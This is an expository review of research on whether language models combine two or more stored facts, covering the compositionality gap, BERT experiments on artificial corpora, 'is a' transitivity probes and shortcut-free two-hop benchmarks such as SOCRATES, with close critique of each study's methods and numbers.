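Here ∨ means "or", so the score is the number of paths on which the model knows both links divided by the number on which it knows at least one. If a model knows only the first link on 60 paths, only the second on 30, and both on 10, its score is 10/100, or 10%. The score shows only how often the model knows both links, since the model is never asked for C given A. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues, however, describe it as a measure of whether a model can compose the two triples.

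Missing knowledge alone can produce scores as low as those in the table. If a model knows each link with probability p, independently of the other, its expected score is p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p). For p = 0.19 this gives 10.5%, almost exactly GPT-3's top-1 score. GPT-4's 6.37% would correspond to knowing about 12% of the links. That seems low for the stronger model, and may reflect how GPT-4 responded to the prompts more than what it knew.

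### The compositionality gap

Models are less likely to answer two-hop questions by simple recall. Press and colleagues used such questions in their 2022 dataset, Compositional Celebrities, where each question is about an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, such as its calling code. Few texts would connect a singer directly to a calling code. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) uses 6,547 of these questions, in 14 types, with 117 countries as bridge entities.

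Press and colleagues asked each question along with its two one-hop parts, and looked at how often a model answered the parts correctly but not the whole. As a fraction, this compositionality gap is:

compositionality gap = # (both hops right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ # (both hops right)

Lower values are better here, unlike with the compositional metric. If the two scores used the same questions, they would sum to 1.

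The gap is measured only over cases where a model gets both hops right, so a model can answer many more two-hop questions without narrowing it. Suppose a small model gets both hops right in 200 of 1,000 cases and the two-hop question right in 100 of those, a gap of 50%. If a larger model gets both hops right in 600 cases and the two-hop question right in 300 of those, it answers three times as many two-hop questions correctly, but its gap is still 50%.

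Press and colleagues found a pattern of this type in the GPT-3 family. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), larger models improved faster on one-hop questions than on two-hop ones, so the gap didn't shrink. The survey takes this to show that the ability to reason doesn't depend on a model's size. One family of models is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and later measurements don't support it.

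Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models. Each prompt gave ten examples and a new input, and the model had to infer the unnamed relations. In one task, the examples paired songs with the artist's year of birth, so the answer for "Heartbreak Hotel" was 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks.

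To compare more models, they took four of the tasks, with 100 questions each:

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2: 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

So the gap did narrow with scale, but by less and less, and it didn't narrow at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The two reasoning models, which could generate up to 2,000 tokens of intermediate steps, had smaller gaps than their counterparts but still failed some questions whose parts they could answer. These results aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-3, because only two of the four tasks chain facts about the world, from a park to its country's capital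 and from a book to its author's year of birth. The remaining tasks are to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, and to add 100 to a number and double the result.

Small models still have a wide gap on simple chains. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests 20 chains on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 one-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions, a gap of 40%. With a second wording it answered 14, a gap of 30%. The models typically stopped one hop early, for example by giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. One chain runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, an answer the tower alone would suggest, so some of the correct answers may not come from composition.

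Model size is only one influence on the gap. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) closed it in a small GPT-2-like model by changing how the training data presented the facts.

The GPT-3 results no longer describe the strongest models. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without writing out any steps, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of a new set of two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. These figures are not compositionality gaps, because they don't exclude questions for which the model lacked one of the facts. But if a model answers a two-hop question correctly only when it knows both facts, 60% accuracy implies a gap of at most 40%. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) reports an informal test of 24 prompts in which GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions with four or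 five hops.

### Checking each fact more than once

This way of measuring the compositionality gap counts a fact as known after one correct answer, which can make a model look worse at composition than it is. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of retrieving a fact each time it needs it. Even after answering both one-hop questions correctly, it would retrieve both facts for the two-hop question only 64% of the time. Its gap would be 36% even if it combined the facts perfectly whenever it retrieved both.

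Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, introduced a "double gate" to deal with this:

1. Ask for each fact in four different wordings, and accept it only if the model is right every time.
2. Ask each sub-question of the full question on its own, and keep the question only if the model gets all of them right.
3. Ask the full question, and count how often the model gets it wrong.

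If G_d is the set of questions that pass both gates at depth d, and E_d is the set of those that the model then answers wrongly, the residual failure rate is:

R(d) = |E_d| ÷ |G_d|

Depth is the number of facts that a question requires. The first gate requires the model to retrieve a fact under all four wordings, whereas Mruthyunjaya and colleagues required only one. A fact that the model retrieves 80% of the time would pass this gate only about 41% of the time.

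Suppose 20 questions pass the second gate and the model gets 6 of them wrong, a failure rate of 30%. Suppose also that 5 of the 20 depend on a fact that the model missed in at least one wording, and that 3 of the 6 errors are among those 5. Applying both gates leaves 15 questions with 3 errors, a failure rate of 20%. In practice, Yu and colleagues found that the first gate removed between 15% and 44% of the questions that passed the second. Overall failure rates fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

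Their main benchmark has 390 questions about the dates of 79 historical events. They used it to compare models whose developers had trained them in different ways after the initial training on text:

- Qwen3-8B learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from human judgments of its answers.
- DeepHermes-3-8B learned to imitate written reasoning.

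The three models recalled the facts almost equally reliably, at 87.7%, 89.9% and 88.0%. At depth 2, however, Qwen3 failed none of its 17 qualifying questions, Qwen2.5 failed 12% of 25, and DeepHermes failed 47% of 19.

These depth-2 questions ask the model to put two events in order, such as the French Revolution (1789) and the first powered flight (1903). The model has to retrieve two dates and compare them, but it doesn't need one date to find the other, so the questions don't chain through a bridge entity. Yu and colleagues included them as an easy check, with more than 50 years between the events in each pair. Random guessing would get about half of them wrong, and DeepHermes did hardly better.

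The samples are also small. The difference between 0 of 17 and 9 of 19 would rarely arise by chance, but 0 of 17 and 3 of 25 could easily come from the same true failure rate. All three scores also have the drawback that each model is scored on a different set of questions, since only those that passed its own gates count. A model that can recall only famous facts is tested only on famous facts, which may be easier.

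The appendices to the study describe three other sets of questions. One avoids the problem by using only facts that several models knew reliably, so that all the models faced the same 360 questions. The table gives the residual failure rates:

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepHermes-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of distant events | 0% of 17 | 12.0% of 25 | 47.4% of 19 | – |
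| Short questions on shared facts | 0% of 360 | 10.8% of 360 | 16.4% of 360 | 16.7% of 360 |
| Harder short questions | 3.4% | 50.4% | 40.2% | 47.9% |
| Science and history, including chains of classes | 21.0% of 100 | 26.5% of 98 | 23.9% of 88 | 32.5% of 77 |

With 360 questions instead of 19, DeepHermes's failure rate drops from 47% to 16%. Qwen3's advantage reappears on the harder questions about dates, where the other three models fail 40% to 50% of the time, but nearly disappears on the mixed set. Yu and colleagues call the overall pattern "composition collapse", meaning that models with equally stable knowledge can differ greatly in how well they combine it. The results support this for questions about dates, but they are much weaker evidence of a general difference in the ability to compose facts.

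### What else raises the failure rate

A wrong answer after two gates can still have other causes. One is the wording of the prompt, which has a large effect. The standard prompt asks for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer, so it doesn't test latent composition. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 the same 122 qualifying questions in three formats. It answered 26.2% correctly with the standard prompt, 19.7% without the request for reasoning, and 15.6% with a plain question. With the plain question, it declined to answer 45.9% of the time, although it had supplied each fact when asked for it separately. Its final answer was the same in all three formats for only 24 of the 122 questions.

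When allowed to write up to 16,000 tokens before answering, Qwen3 corrected 23 of its 32 earlier failures on questions that needed four or more facts. Many of the failures therefore came from too little reasoning before answering rather than a lasting inability to combine the facts.

Grading errors also inflate the failure rates. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each answer, and one of the researchers checked 225 of its grades. When Gemini marked an answer correct, the researcher agreed 89% of the time. But Gemini marked only about 57% of the answers that the researcher considered right as correct. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so Gemini's usual error rate is probably lower. In a separate review of 251 apparent failures, the researchers attributed 70, or 28%, to scoring or formatting. Of the other 181, 88 were confusions about the order of events or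 the boundaries of a period.

A model that knows the facts can also fail the gates because it doesn't follow instructions. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, almost never passed the first gate. Llama-3-8B had 0% stability, and Yu and colleagues take such results to mean that base models lack the facts. But a model of this size is unlikely to have learned none of the dates. Base models probably haven't learned to answer in the format the prompt required.

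On longer questions, the failure rate depends heavily on the task. When it had to retrieve four dates, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of the questions about which events came after a given one, but 92.9% of those that required ranking all the events. Ranking is a stricter test because one pair out of order makes the whole answer wrong.

Yu and colleagues then used the double gate to test whether training improves composition. They trained Qwen2.5 in three ways on questions at depths 2 and 4, and compared its failure rates at depth 4. The rate was 69.8% before training. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers reduced it to 24.5%. Training on the correct answers reduced it only to 63.8%, and training on written reasoning with the answers raised it to 76.9%. Knowledge of the individual facts changed by only a few points, so the researchers credit reinforcement learning with improving composition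 itself.

Some of this gain may come from memorization. The training set had 120 questions, the same number the benchmark has at depths 2 and 4. Later runs used 210 questions for depths 2, 4 and 6, and 300 for depths 2 to 8, which also match the benchmark's totals if its odd-numbered depths are excluded. If the training questions were the test questions, the model could have learned which answers earned a reward. The improvement also shrank at depths further from those in training, from 45 points at depth 4 to 19 at depth 6 and 7 at depth 8, which would fit memorization. But memorization can't easily explain why the model improved at depth 6, which the first run didn't train on, or why training directly on the answers helped so little.

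The part of the study most similar to the chain from Ada to Clara used invented facts in the prompt, including family relations and the positions of objects. Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 failed 32 (88.9%) of the 36 questions for which it answered every sub-question correctly, and conclude that the model has difficulty combining facts rather than retrieving them. But the numbers are inconsistent. The failures listed for each question type add up to 28, or 77.8%. For one type of spatial question, the model's overall accuracy was 97% on 33 questions, which allows for one error, yet the same table lists 11 failures among the 12 questions whose sub-questions were all answered correctly. The double gate has therefore not yet produced a reliable failure rate for chains through a bridge entity.

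## What masked models infer

BERT scored 20% on mined composite triples, but it had been trained on Wikipedia, so it may have learned those conclusions directly rather than inferred them. Kassner and colleagues removed this doubt by training BERT from scratch on artificial facts about entities with names like "e14" and keeping some conclusions out of the training text. If the model produced one of these conclusions, it must have inferred it from other facts.

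### Six rules in an artificial corpus

They generated a separate training text for each of six rules, using a vocabulary of 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes (properties such as "fast"). For composition, the procedure was:

1. Draw three relations at random: r1, r2 and r3.
2. Draw three entities, A, B and C, and write down the premises (A, r1, B) and (B, r2, C) and the conclusion (A, r3, C). Do this 800 times.
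3. Repeat both steps for 20 sets of relations.
4. Put all the premises and a random 90% of the conclusions into the training text, and keep the other 10% for the test.

Half of the 500 relations followed no rule and supplied random facts. The texts for the other five rules had one premise per conclusion instead of two. In the test, BERT had to fill in the object of each held-out conclusion, as in "A r3 ____". If a query had n correct objects, the score was the share of BERT's top n answers that were correct.

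| Rule | Example | Precision on training facts | Precision on held-out conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle ⇔ Michelle married Barack | 99.97% | 98.40% |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly ⇔ a bird is able to fly | 99.95% | 98.28% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer ⇔ soccer thrills John | 99.99% | 87.21% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal ⇒ a dog has hair | 100.00% | 80.53% |
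| Negation | Jupiter is big ⇔ Jupiter is not small | 99.98% | 20.54% |
| Composition | A r1 B and B r2 C ⇒ A r3 C | 99.98% | 0.01% |

BERT memorised nearly all the training facts for composition but got almost none of the held-out conclusions right. Guessing at random among the 5,000 entities would be right about 0.02% of the time. For each set of relations, the training text contained about 720 conclusions along with their premises, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure. Training for longer didn't help, nor did varying the number of layers from 1 to 12. Later experiments with autoregressive models trained from scratch, such as those in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, also found failures on two-hop questions.

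The middling results for implication and negation suggest that BERT relies on many examples of the same pairing. In the implication text, hundreds of entities share one attribute and the four others it implies, so BERT can learn from many other mammals that a mammal has hair. The negation text lacks this repetition because each of the 1,000 attributes has its own opposite. When Kassner and colleagues reduced the number of attributes to 125, precision rose from 20.54% to 91%. But BERT still hadn't learned what "not" means in general. Kassner and colleagues also added attributes without opposites, and for 38% of these, BERT predicted the same attribute with and without "not".

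### Chaining or filling in a grid

Kassner and colleagues then added structure to the composition text by dividing the entities into groups of ten and making each relation hold between whole groups. If r1 connects the first group to the second, each member of the first has relation r1 to each member of the second, which makes 100 facts. Similarly, r2 connects the second group to the third, and r3 connects the first to the third. They also included facts about which entities belong to the same group. They again held out 10% of the conclusions, and this time BERT's precision peaked at 76%.

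They concluded that BERT can learn two-hop rules if the entities and relations have a rich enough structure. As a real-world parallel, they noted that planes are faster than cars and cars are faster than bikes, so planes are faster than bikes.

However, BERT could have found the held-out conclusions without chaining facts. The r3 facts between the first and third groups form a ten-by-ten grid, and about 90 of its 100 cells are in the training text. If (A, r3, C) is missing, the text typically still connects A by r3 to about eight of the other nine members of C's group, and connects about eight of the other nine members of A's group to C. A model can fill in the gap from these facts without using the second group, which contains the bridge entity.

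Another of their experiments suggests that BERT learns such patterns easily. When each fact appeared once, a one-layer version memorised all the facts that fitted a group's pattern but only about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, it learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the facts that fitted the pattern dropped to about 90%.

One could separate the two explanations by holding out all 100 r3 facts between two groups, while keeping r3 facts between other groups in training so the model can still learn the rule. The model could then reach the answer only through the middle group. Kassner and colleagues don't report such a test, and holding out individual facts at random would almost never remove all 100 facts between two groups.

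Kassner and colleagues also don't specify whether test precision counts correct answers that appear in the training text. The query "A r3 ____" has ten correct answers in this experiment, and about nine of them are in that text. If those nine count, BERT could have scored up to about 90% from memory. The 76% is therefore, at best, evidence that BERT generalises over groups, and it is weak evidence of chaining.

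### Right answers without the right rule

The 98.40% for symmetry isn't clear proof that BERT learned a rule, because BERT was treating every relation as symmetric. Kassner and colleagues then tested the relations that supplied random facts. If the training text contained (A, r, B) for one of these, they asked "B r ____", and BERT answered "A" in close to 100% of cases. The original test couldn't detect this overgeneralization because all its held-out conclusions came from relations that were symmetric. A test built from closed triangles has the same flaw, since it leaves out the counterexamples.

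Nothing in BERT's training text indicated that any relation was not symmetric, so the researchers added relations in which A leads to B but B leads to someone other than A. BERT memorised these facts too, but it wrongly treated 85.15% of held-out cases as symmetric.

BERT had the same problem with inversion. From "John loves soccer", it could correctly predict "soccer thrills John" but might also incorrectly predict "John thrills soccer" and "soccer loves John". Once the training text included evidence against reversing the relations, precision on the correct inversions fell from 87.21% to 17%.

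A model could get these high scores with a much simpler method, which is to name the entity that appeared next to B in training when given B. This gives the right answer for every symmetric relation but the wrong one for most others. To show that a model has learned a rule, a test therefore also needs cases where the rule doesn't apply. For composition, a test could use facts about who employs Ada and which city the employer is in, and check that the model doesn't conclude she was born there.

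Masked training directly teaches part of this habit. When it hides A in the sentence "A married B", the model practises recovering A from B, which is what the reversed question requires. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested how much this practice matters. Their models saw most facts in both directions, but learned the test facts only as "A > B" and then had to answer "B < ____". Masked models scored 100% on an artificial dataset, 60.2% on comparisons between nonsense words and 86.4% on fictional celebrities, while ordinary autoregressive models scored near zero. When training never hid A, the masked models' scores fell to 0% on all three. (The artificial dataset used a model trained from scratch, and the other two used BERT-large.)

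In the masked models, a fact and its reverse produced very different activations. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this to suggest that the models store the two directions as separate entries, although their methods could miss a more complicated connection between them.

Recovering A from "____ married B" is still not quite the same as recovering it from "B married ____", where the blank is on the other side. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how practice on one can help with the other. They study masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several rounds. In a simplified model with one layer, the support that a visible word B gives to the answer A is:

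support = α × Y(A, B)

Here α is the attention that the blank gives to B, which depends on their positions, and Y(A, B) is the stored strength of the link from B to A, which doesn't depend on position. Training on "____ married B" increases Y(A, B), and the model uses the same value to fill in the blank in "B married ____".

The same equation suggests why composition is much harder. The two premises strengthen the links between A and B and between B and C, but no training sentence contains both A and C, so nothing strengthens the link from A to C. When the one-layer model learns to predict B from A, the update even slightly weakens the links from A to all other answers, including C. This only partly explains BERT's failure. A deeper network could in principle find B first and then use it to find C, and BERT encodes positions differently from the models that Jeon and colleagues analyse.

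Kassner and colleagues also checked whether models trained on real text answered consistently when a relation was turned around. For each relation, they ran BERT-large and RoBERTa-large and reported whichever was more consistent:

| Relation | Consistent pairs | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares borders with | 152 | 152 | 2 |
| Is the capital of | 59 | 59 | 1 |
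| Is the opposite of | 179 | 170 | 71 |
| Is larger or smaller than (countries) | 54 | 23 | 99 |
| Is larger or smaller than (planets) | 9 | 9 | 36 |

The first two relations are common in print, so memory could explain the near-perfect results. The models did well on opposites partly by association, since they also completed "high is the same as ____" with "low". They did worse on sizes than coin flips, which would give inconsistent answers about half the time. They often chose the same word in both directions, making Brazil smaller than Russia and Russia smaller than Brazil. A model that answers this way has no usable ordering of countries by size, so it can't make transitive inferences about them.

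### "Is a" in BERT

The main test of transitive reasoning in BERT used the relation "is a". In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) drew 1,665 chains from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses from specific to general. One chain runs from "humanoid" through "automaton" to "artifact". Each chain gives three true pairs (A is a B, B is a C and A is a C), and Lin and Ng added an equal number of false pairs, for 9,990 pairs in total.

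Lin and Ng didn't ask BERT to fill in blanks. They ran BERT-base on an example sentence for each word and took the vector, a list of 768 numbers, that the last layer produced for that word. They joined the vectors of the two words in a pair, and a simple classifier labelled each test pair "true" or "false" by copying the label of the most similar training pair. The test set had 666 chains and as many false pairs as true ones. The results are averages over three training sets of 333 chains each:

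| Pairs | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| All true and false pairs | 72.6% |
| A is a B | 63.1% |
| B is a C | 66.3% |
| A is a C | 66.2% |
| A is a C, when both premises were right | 82.4% |

Lin and Ng conclude that BERT doesn't fully respect transitivity, since the classifier still missed 17.6% of the conclusions after getting both premises right. But the rise in accuracy from 66.2% to 82.4% seems to suggest that the premises helped. The published figures allow a rough version of the control that the compositional metric lacks, which is accuracy on the conclusion when the classifier missed at least one premise. That accuracy must have been between 38.5% and 59.5%, depending on how often the classifier got both premises right together. Accuracy on the conclusion was therefore 23 to 44 percentage points higher when the classifier got both premises right.

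The classifier could produce this advantage without any inference. It compares the pair (A, C) with a training pair (A′, C′) using the squared distance:

d² = ‖A − A′‖² + ‖C − C′‖²

The first term also appears when the classifier compares (A, B) with a training pair, and the second appears when it compares (B, C). Suppose the vector for "humanoid" is close to those of words that come first in true training pairs, and the vector for "artifact" is close to those of words that come second. The classifier will then tend to get all three pairs right, without using B to classify (A, C). The results by distance fit this explanation, since accuracy on true pairs was 65.8% for words one link apart and 65.6% for words four links apart. It fell to 58.3% at six links, but that figure is based on only 40 pairs.

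Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, point out another weakness. Lin and Ng's training pairs included indirect ones, so the classifier had already seen pairs of the form "A is a C" labelled true.

Familiar words can also inflate the scores. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, had already warned that a classifier's high score doesn't mean that BERT understands a concept. According to Cao and colleagues, the classifier in that study exceeded 90% accuracy when it had seen the more specific word of a pair in training, but stayed below 60% when both words were new. Lin and Ng separated their training and test data by chain, not by word, so a general term like "artifact" could appear in both.

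Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, found a similar gap between what a classifier can extract and how BERT organises its vectors. A classifier using BERT-base's vectors distinguished category, part-whole and functional relations with 79% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But pairs with the same type of relation clustered only after BERT was trained to distinguish these relations.

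### Facts inserted during pretraining

Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested whether BERT makes inferences while it is learning. They used facts such as "A robin is a bird" and "A bird can fly", which together imply "A robin can fly". (This is a composite triple in which the third relation is the same as the second.) They trained BERT-base for a million steps on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and saved a copy every 50,000 steps. With each copy, they did the following:

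1. Insert 20 facts like "A bird can fly" into a batch of 256 training sentences.
2. Update the model's weights once on this batch.
3. Compare the probability of "fly" in "A robin can ____" before and after the update.

The measure is the change in log-probability:

change = log p(fly | weights after) − log p(fly | weights before)

They had 711 sets of facts and repeated the procedure 200 times per copy, so that each set appeared in five different batches. For comparison, they computed the same change for a wrong answer from a neighbouring category, such as "swim", which fish do. If BERT infers that robins can fly, "fly" should gain more than "swim", and the margin should grow if BERT gets better at such inferences during pretraining.

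The update taught BERT the inserted fact, raising the probability of its right answer more than that of the wrong one. But near the end of pretraining, inserting "A bird can fly" raised the probability of "A robin can fly" no more than that of "A robin can swim". Throughout the second half of pretraining, it raised the probability of "A robin is a fish" more than that of "A robin is a bird". Inserting "A robin is a bird" also raised the probability of the wrong properties more than that of the right ones.

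Part of this may be because an unlikely answer has more room to gain, so Porada and colleagues also looked at where each answer ranked among BERT's predictions. The average of 1/rank changed by only a few ten-thousandths, with no clear difference between right and wrong answers.

The first version of the study concluded that BERT "does not acquire commonsense knowledge from premises and learned inferences". The version published in 2022 concludes more narrowly that BERT's ability to do so doesn't improve during pretraining, which is closer to what the experiment can support. A single update changes the model only slightly, and BERT's pretraining data probably already included the fact that robins fly, so the inserted fact could add less.

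The same BERT could learn to make these inferences when trained directly on labelled examples. It then judged statements like "robins can fly" with 89% accuracy when the prompt gave only "birds can fly". The other premise, that robins are birds, had to come from its weights.

Repeating the inserted facts may also matter. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) added facts about eight invented entities to every training batch for 5,000 steps, using autoregressive models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The entities formed a tree of categories, but the text stated only each entity's properties and never named the categories. When a model learned a new property for one entity, it also assigned that property a fairly high probability for the entity's closest relative. For that relative, it assigned lower probabilities to properties of more distant entities. This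 difference disappeared when relatives shared no other properties.

Models with more prior pretraining showed a stronger effect, whereas Porada and colleagues had found no improvement over time. Larger models showed a weaker effect, perhaps because they memorised the individual facts faster. But the models had no statement like "a robin is a bird" to chain, so the effect is again generalisation over groups.

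### Newer and larger masked models

The BERT studies tested models that are small by current standards. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, and Kassner and colleagues trained it on far less text than models in practical use get. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes masked diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters, about 900 times as many.

Cao and colleagues ran a stricter version of the "is a" test on newer models. Their classifier trained only on direct pairs, such as robin and bird, and no word from its training pairs appeared in the test. They then tested it on pairs two to nine links apart, such as robin and animal. In the table, a score of 0 means that the classifier did no better than one trained on random vectors, and higher is better:

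| Model | Type | Direct pairs | Indirect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | Masked | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | Masked diffusion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Autoregressive | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| fastText | One fixed vector per word | 0.12 | −0.06 |

Scores on indirect pairs fell as the distance grew and were even lower for the reverse relation, from general to specific. LLaDA did worse than ModernBERT despite having about 20 times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to help. But the classifier did poorly even on direct pairs, so the low scores on indirect pairs don't necessarily reflect a problem with transitivity. Like Lin and Ng, Cao and colleagues examined the models' vectors rather than their answers, and a model may be able to answer questions that this type of classifier can't.

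None of these recent studies repeats Kassner and colleagues' composition experiment on a larger masked model. LLaDA2.0 would be an awkward choice because its developers converted it from autoregressive models, so if it succeeded, the ability could have come from either kind of training.

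## Two-hop answers without written steps: inference or shortcut

When Kassner and colleagues trained BERT on artificial facts, they could keep a conclusion out of the training text. Researchers who test GPT-4o or Gemini can't do this, because these models are already trained, usually on text that outsiders can't search. So they have to find questions that a model is unlikely to get right unless it combines two facts.

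A model can answer that the spouse of Ada's father is Clara without working out who the father is. If Ada and Clara often appear in the same articles, training may have linked their names directly, and the model may produce "Clara" because of that link. Yang and colleagues call this a subject-object shortcut, and their question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics has this problem. Part of a name can have the same effect. For example, the "Washington" in "University of Washington" suggests the United States.

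A relation-object shortcut uses even less of the question. Many sentences that contain "hosted in the country of" continue with "the United States", so a model that always finishes them this way will sometimes be right, whoever the question is about. *REALHOP* (2026) also warns of shorter paths that a question's author overlooked. For example, a question may ask who created the main character of a novel. The intended chain goes from the novel to the character and then to the creator, but a model can go straight from the novel to its author, who is nearly always the character's creator.

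Much of the earlier evidence for two-hop inference could have come from these shortcuts. Yang and colleagues checked Compositional Celebrities, the dataset behind the compositionality gap, against Dolma, an open collection of training text. For 7,415 of the 8,693 questions, or 85%, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. The share was 100% for questions about the capital of the celebrity's country, but 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. A single shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the link, so models may have used a shortcut on far fewer than 85% of the questions.

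### How SOCRATES excludes shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning", and a scoring procedure to go with it. They took these steps:

1. Choose pairs of Wikidata relations whose facts are well known separately but rarely combined in writing. Avoid answers with few possible values, such as blood types, because guesses would too often be right.
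2. Drop chains in which A and C also have a direct link, names that reveal the bridge entity, and relations with several answers, such as a person's children.
3. Turn the remaining chains into unfinished sentences, using several handwritten templates per relation. This gave about 100,000 cases.
4. Search 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections, and remove every case in which A and C appear in the same document under any of their names.
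5. Ask each model the question again with A missing, so that "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" becomes "the year the person was born", and once more with only "the year". If the model gets the full question right and also one of these versions, exclude the case as guessable.
6. Exclude correct answers in which the model lists several candidates or writes the intermediate step, as in "1984, United States".

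The document search removed about 93% of the cases, leaving 7,232. The search can only be an approximation for models whose training data is secret. However, the question types with high scores still scored high when the researchers extended the search to the whole web through Google.

Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, counting only questions for which it knows both facts. Apart from the exclusions, this is one minus the compositionality gap.

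The guessing check probably makes the score a little too low. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 30 of the two-hop questions correctly, including 10 that it also gets right with the name missing. The check excludes those 10, so the score is 20/90, or 22%, instead of 30%. But the model may have combined the facts in some of those 10, even though it could have guessed the answers.

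### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two best, both from 2024, did very well when the bridge entity was a country and very badly when it was a year:

| Bridge entity | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are weak evidence about latent composition in general, because the bridge is a year in 96% of the questions. This imbalance comes from the document search, because a person's name often shares a document with facts about their country but rarely with the name of whoever won a prize in the year they were born. One type of question, which asks who won a prize such as the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's year of birth, accounts for 4,484 cases.

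Most of the country questions, 101 of 166, ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. There are nearly 200 countries, so guessing can't explain a score above 80%. But a university's name may still reveal its country through its language, even after the researchers removed the most obvious cases. If a model recognises a name as Polish, it can identify the bridge entity, Poland, without recalling where the university is, and then needs to retrieve only the anthem.

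Even the low year scores may overstate how often models compose the two facts. If a model narrowed a person's birth year to the right two decades and picked one of the 20 or so literature laureates from that period at random, it would be right about 5% of the time, close to GPT-4o's score. The guessing check wouldn't detect this because it withholds the person's name, which the model needs to estimate the decades.

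With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. Unreliable recall of the facts is therefore unlikely to explain the low score, since the model also has to recall them when it writes the steps down. There were almost no questions that a model could answer latently but not with written steps. Larger models had only a small advantage in latent composition. On questions where all the compared models knew both facts, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

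To measure the effect of their precautions, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but no filtering, and scored models on it without the exclusions. On average, models scored about three times as high on this dataset. Shortcuts are probably the main reason, but the fame of the entities could also contribute. The filter removes people and institutions that share a document with the answer, and these tend to be more famous. Models may combine facts about famous entities more easily, even without a shortcut.

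OLMo 7B, a small model with public training data, provided more direct evidence of composition. The researchers could check that A and C never occurred in the same training sequence, and they tested 557 copies of the model saved during training. For 110 two-hop questions, OLMo stated both single facts correctly at some point and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 cases it had learned the single facts first, as one would expect if it was combining them. One correct answer among so many copies is a lenient standard, so this shows at most that a small model can occasionally compose facts.

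Yang and colleagues explain the difference between countries and years only tentatively. They suspect that training text more often presents facts about a country together or already combined. They also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues (2024) that composition is harder for relations of high arity, and they count relations that run through a year among these. But the proof covers only single-layer transformers, and the models Yang and colleagues tested are much deeper. Inside one of these models, traces of the bridge entity also appeared more often for countries than for years.

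Another possible explanation is that models have trouble using a number they have just worked out to look up another fact. A newer dataset offers some evidence, because the intermediate answer in most of its chains is a number.

### Chains that run through numbers

At the start of 2026, Greenblatt published results on a set of questions with two to four hops. Most chains begin with a question that has a whole number as its answer, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The number then leads to one of the following:

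- the element with that atomic number
- the state that was in that position in the order of joining the union
- the winner of a Nobel Prize, an acting Oscar or the Miss America contest for the year 1900 plus the number

One two-hop question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Longer chains continue from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from a prizewinner to their year or day of birth.

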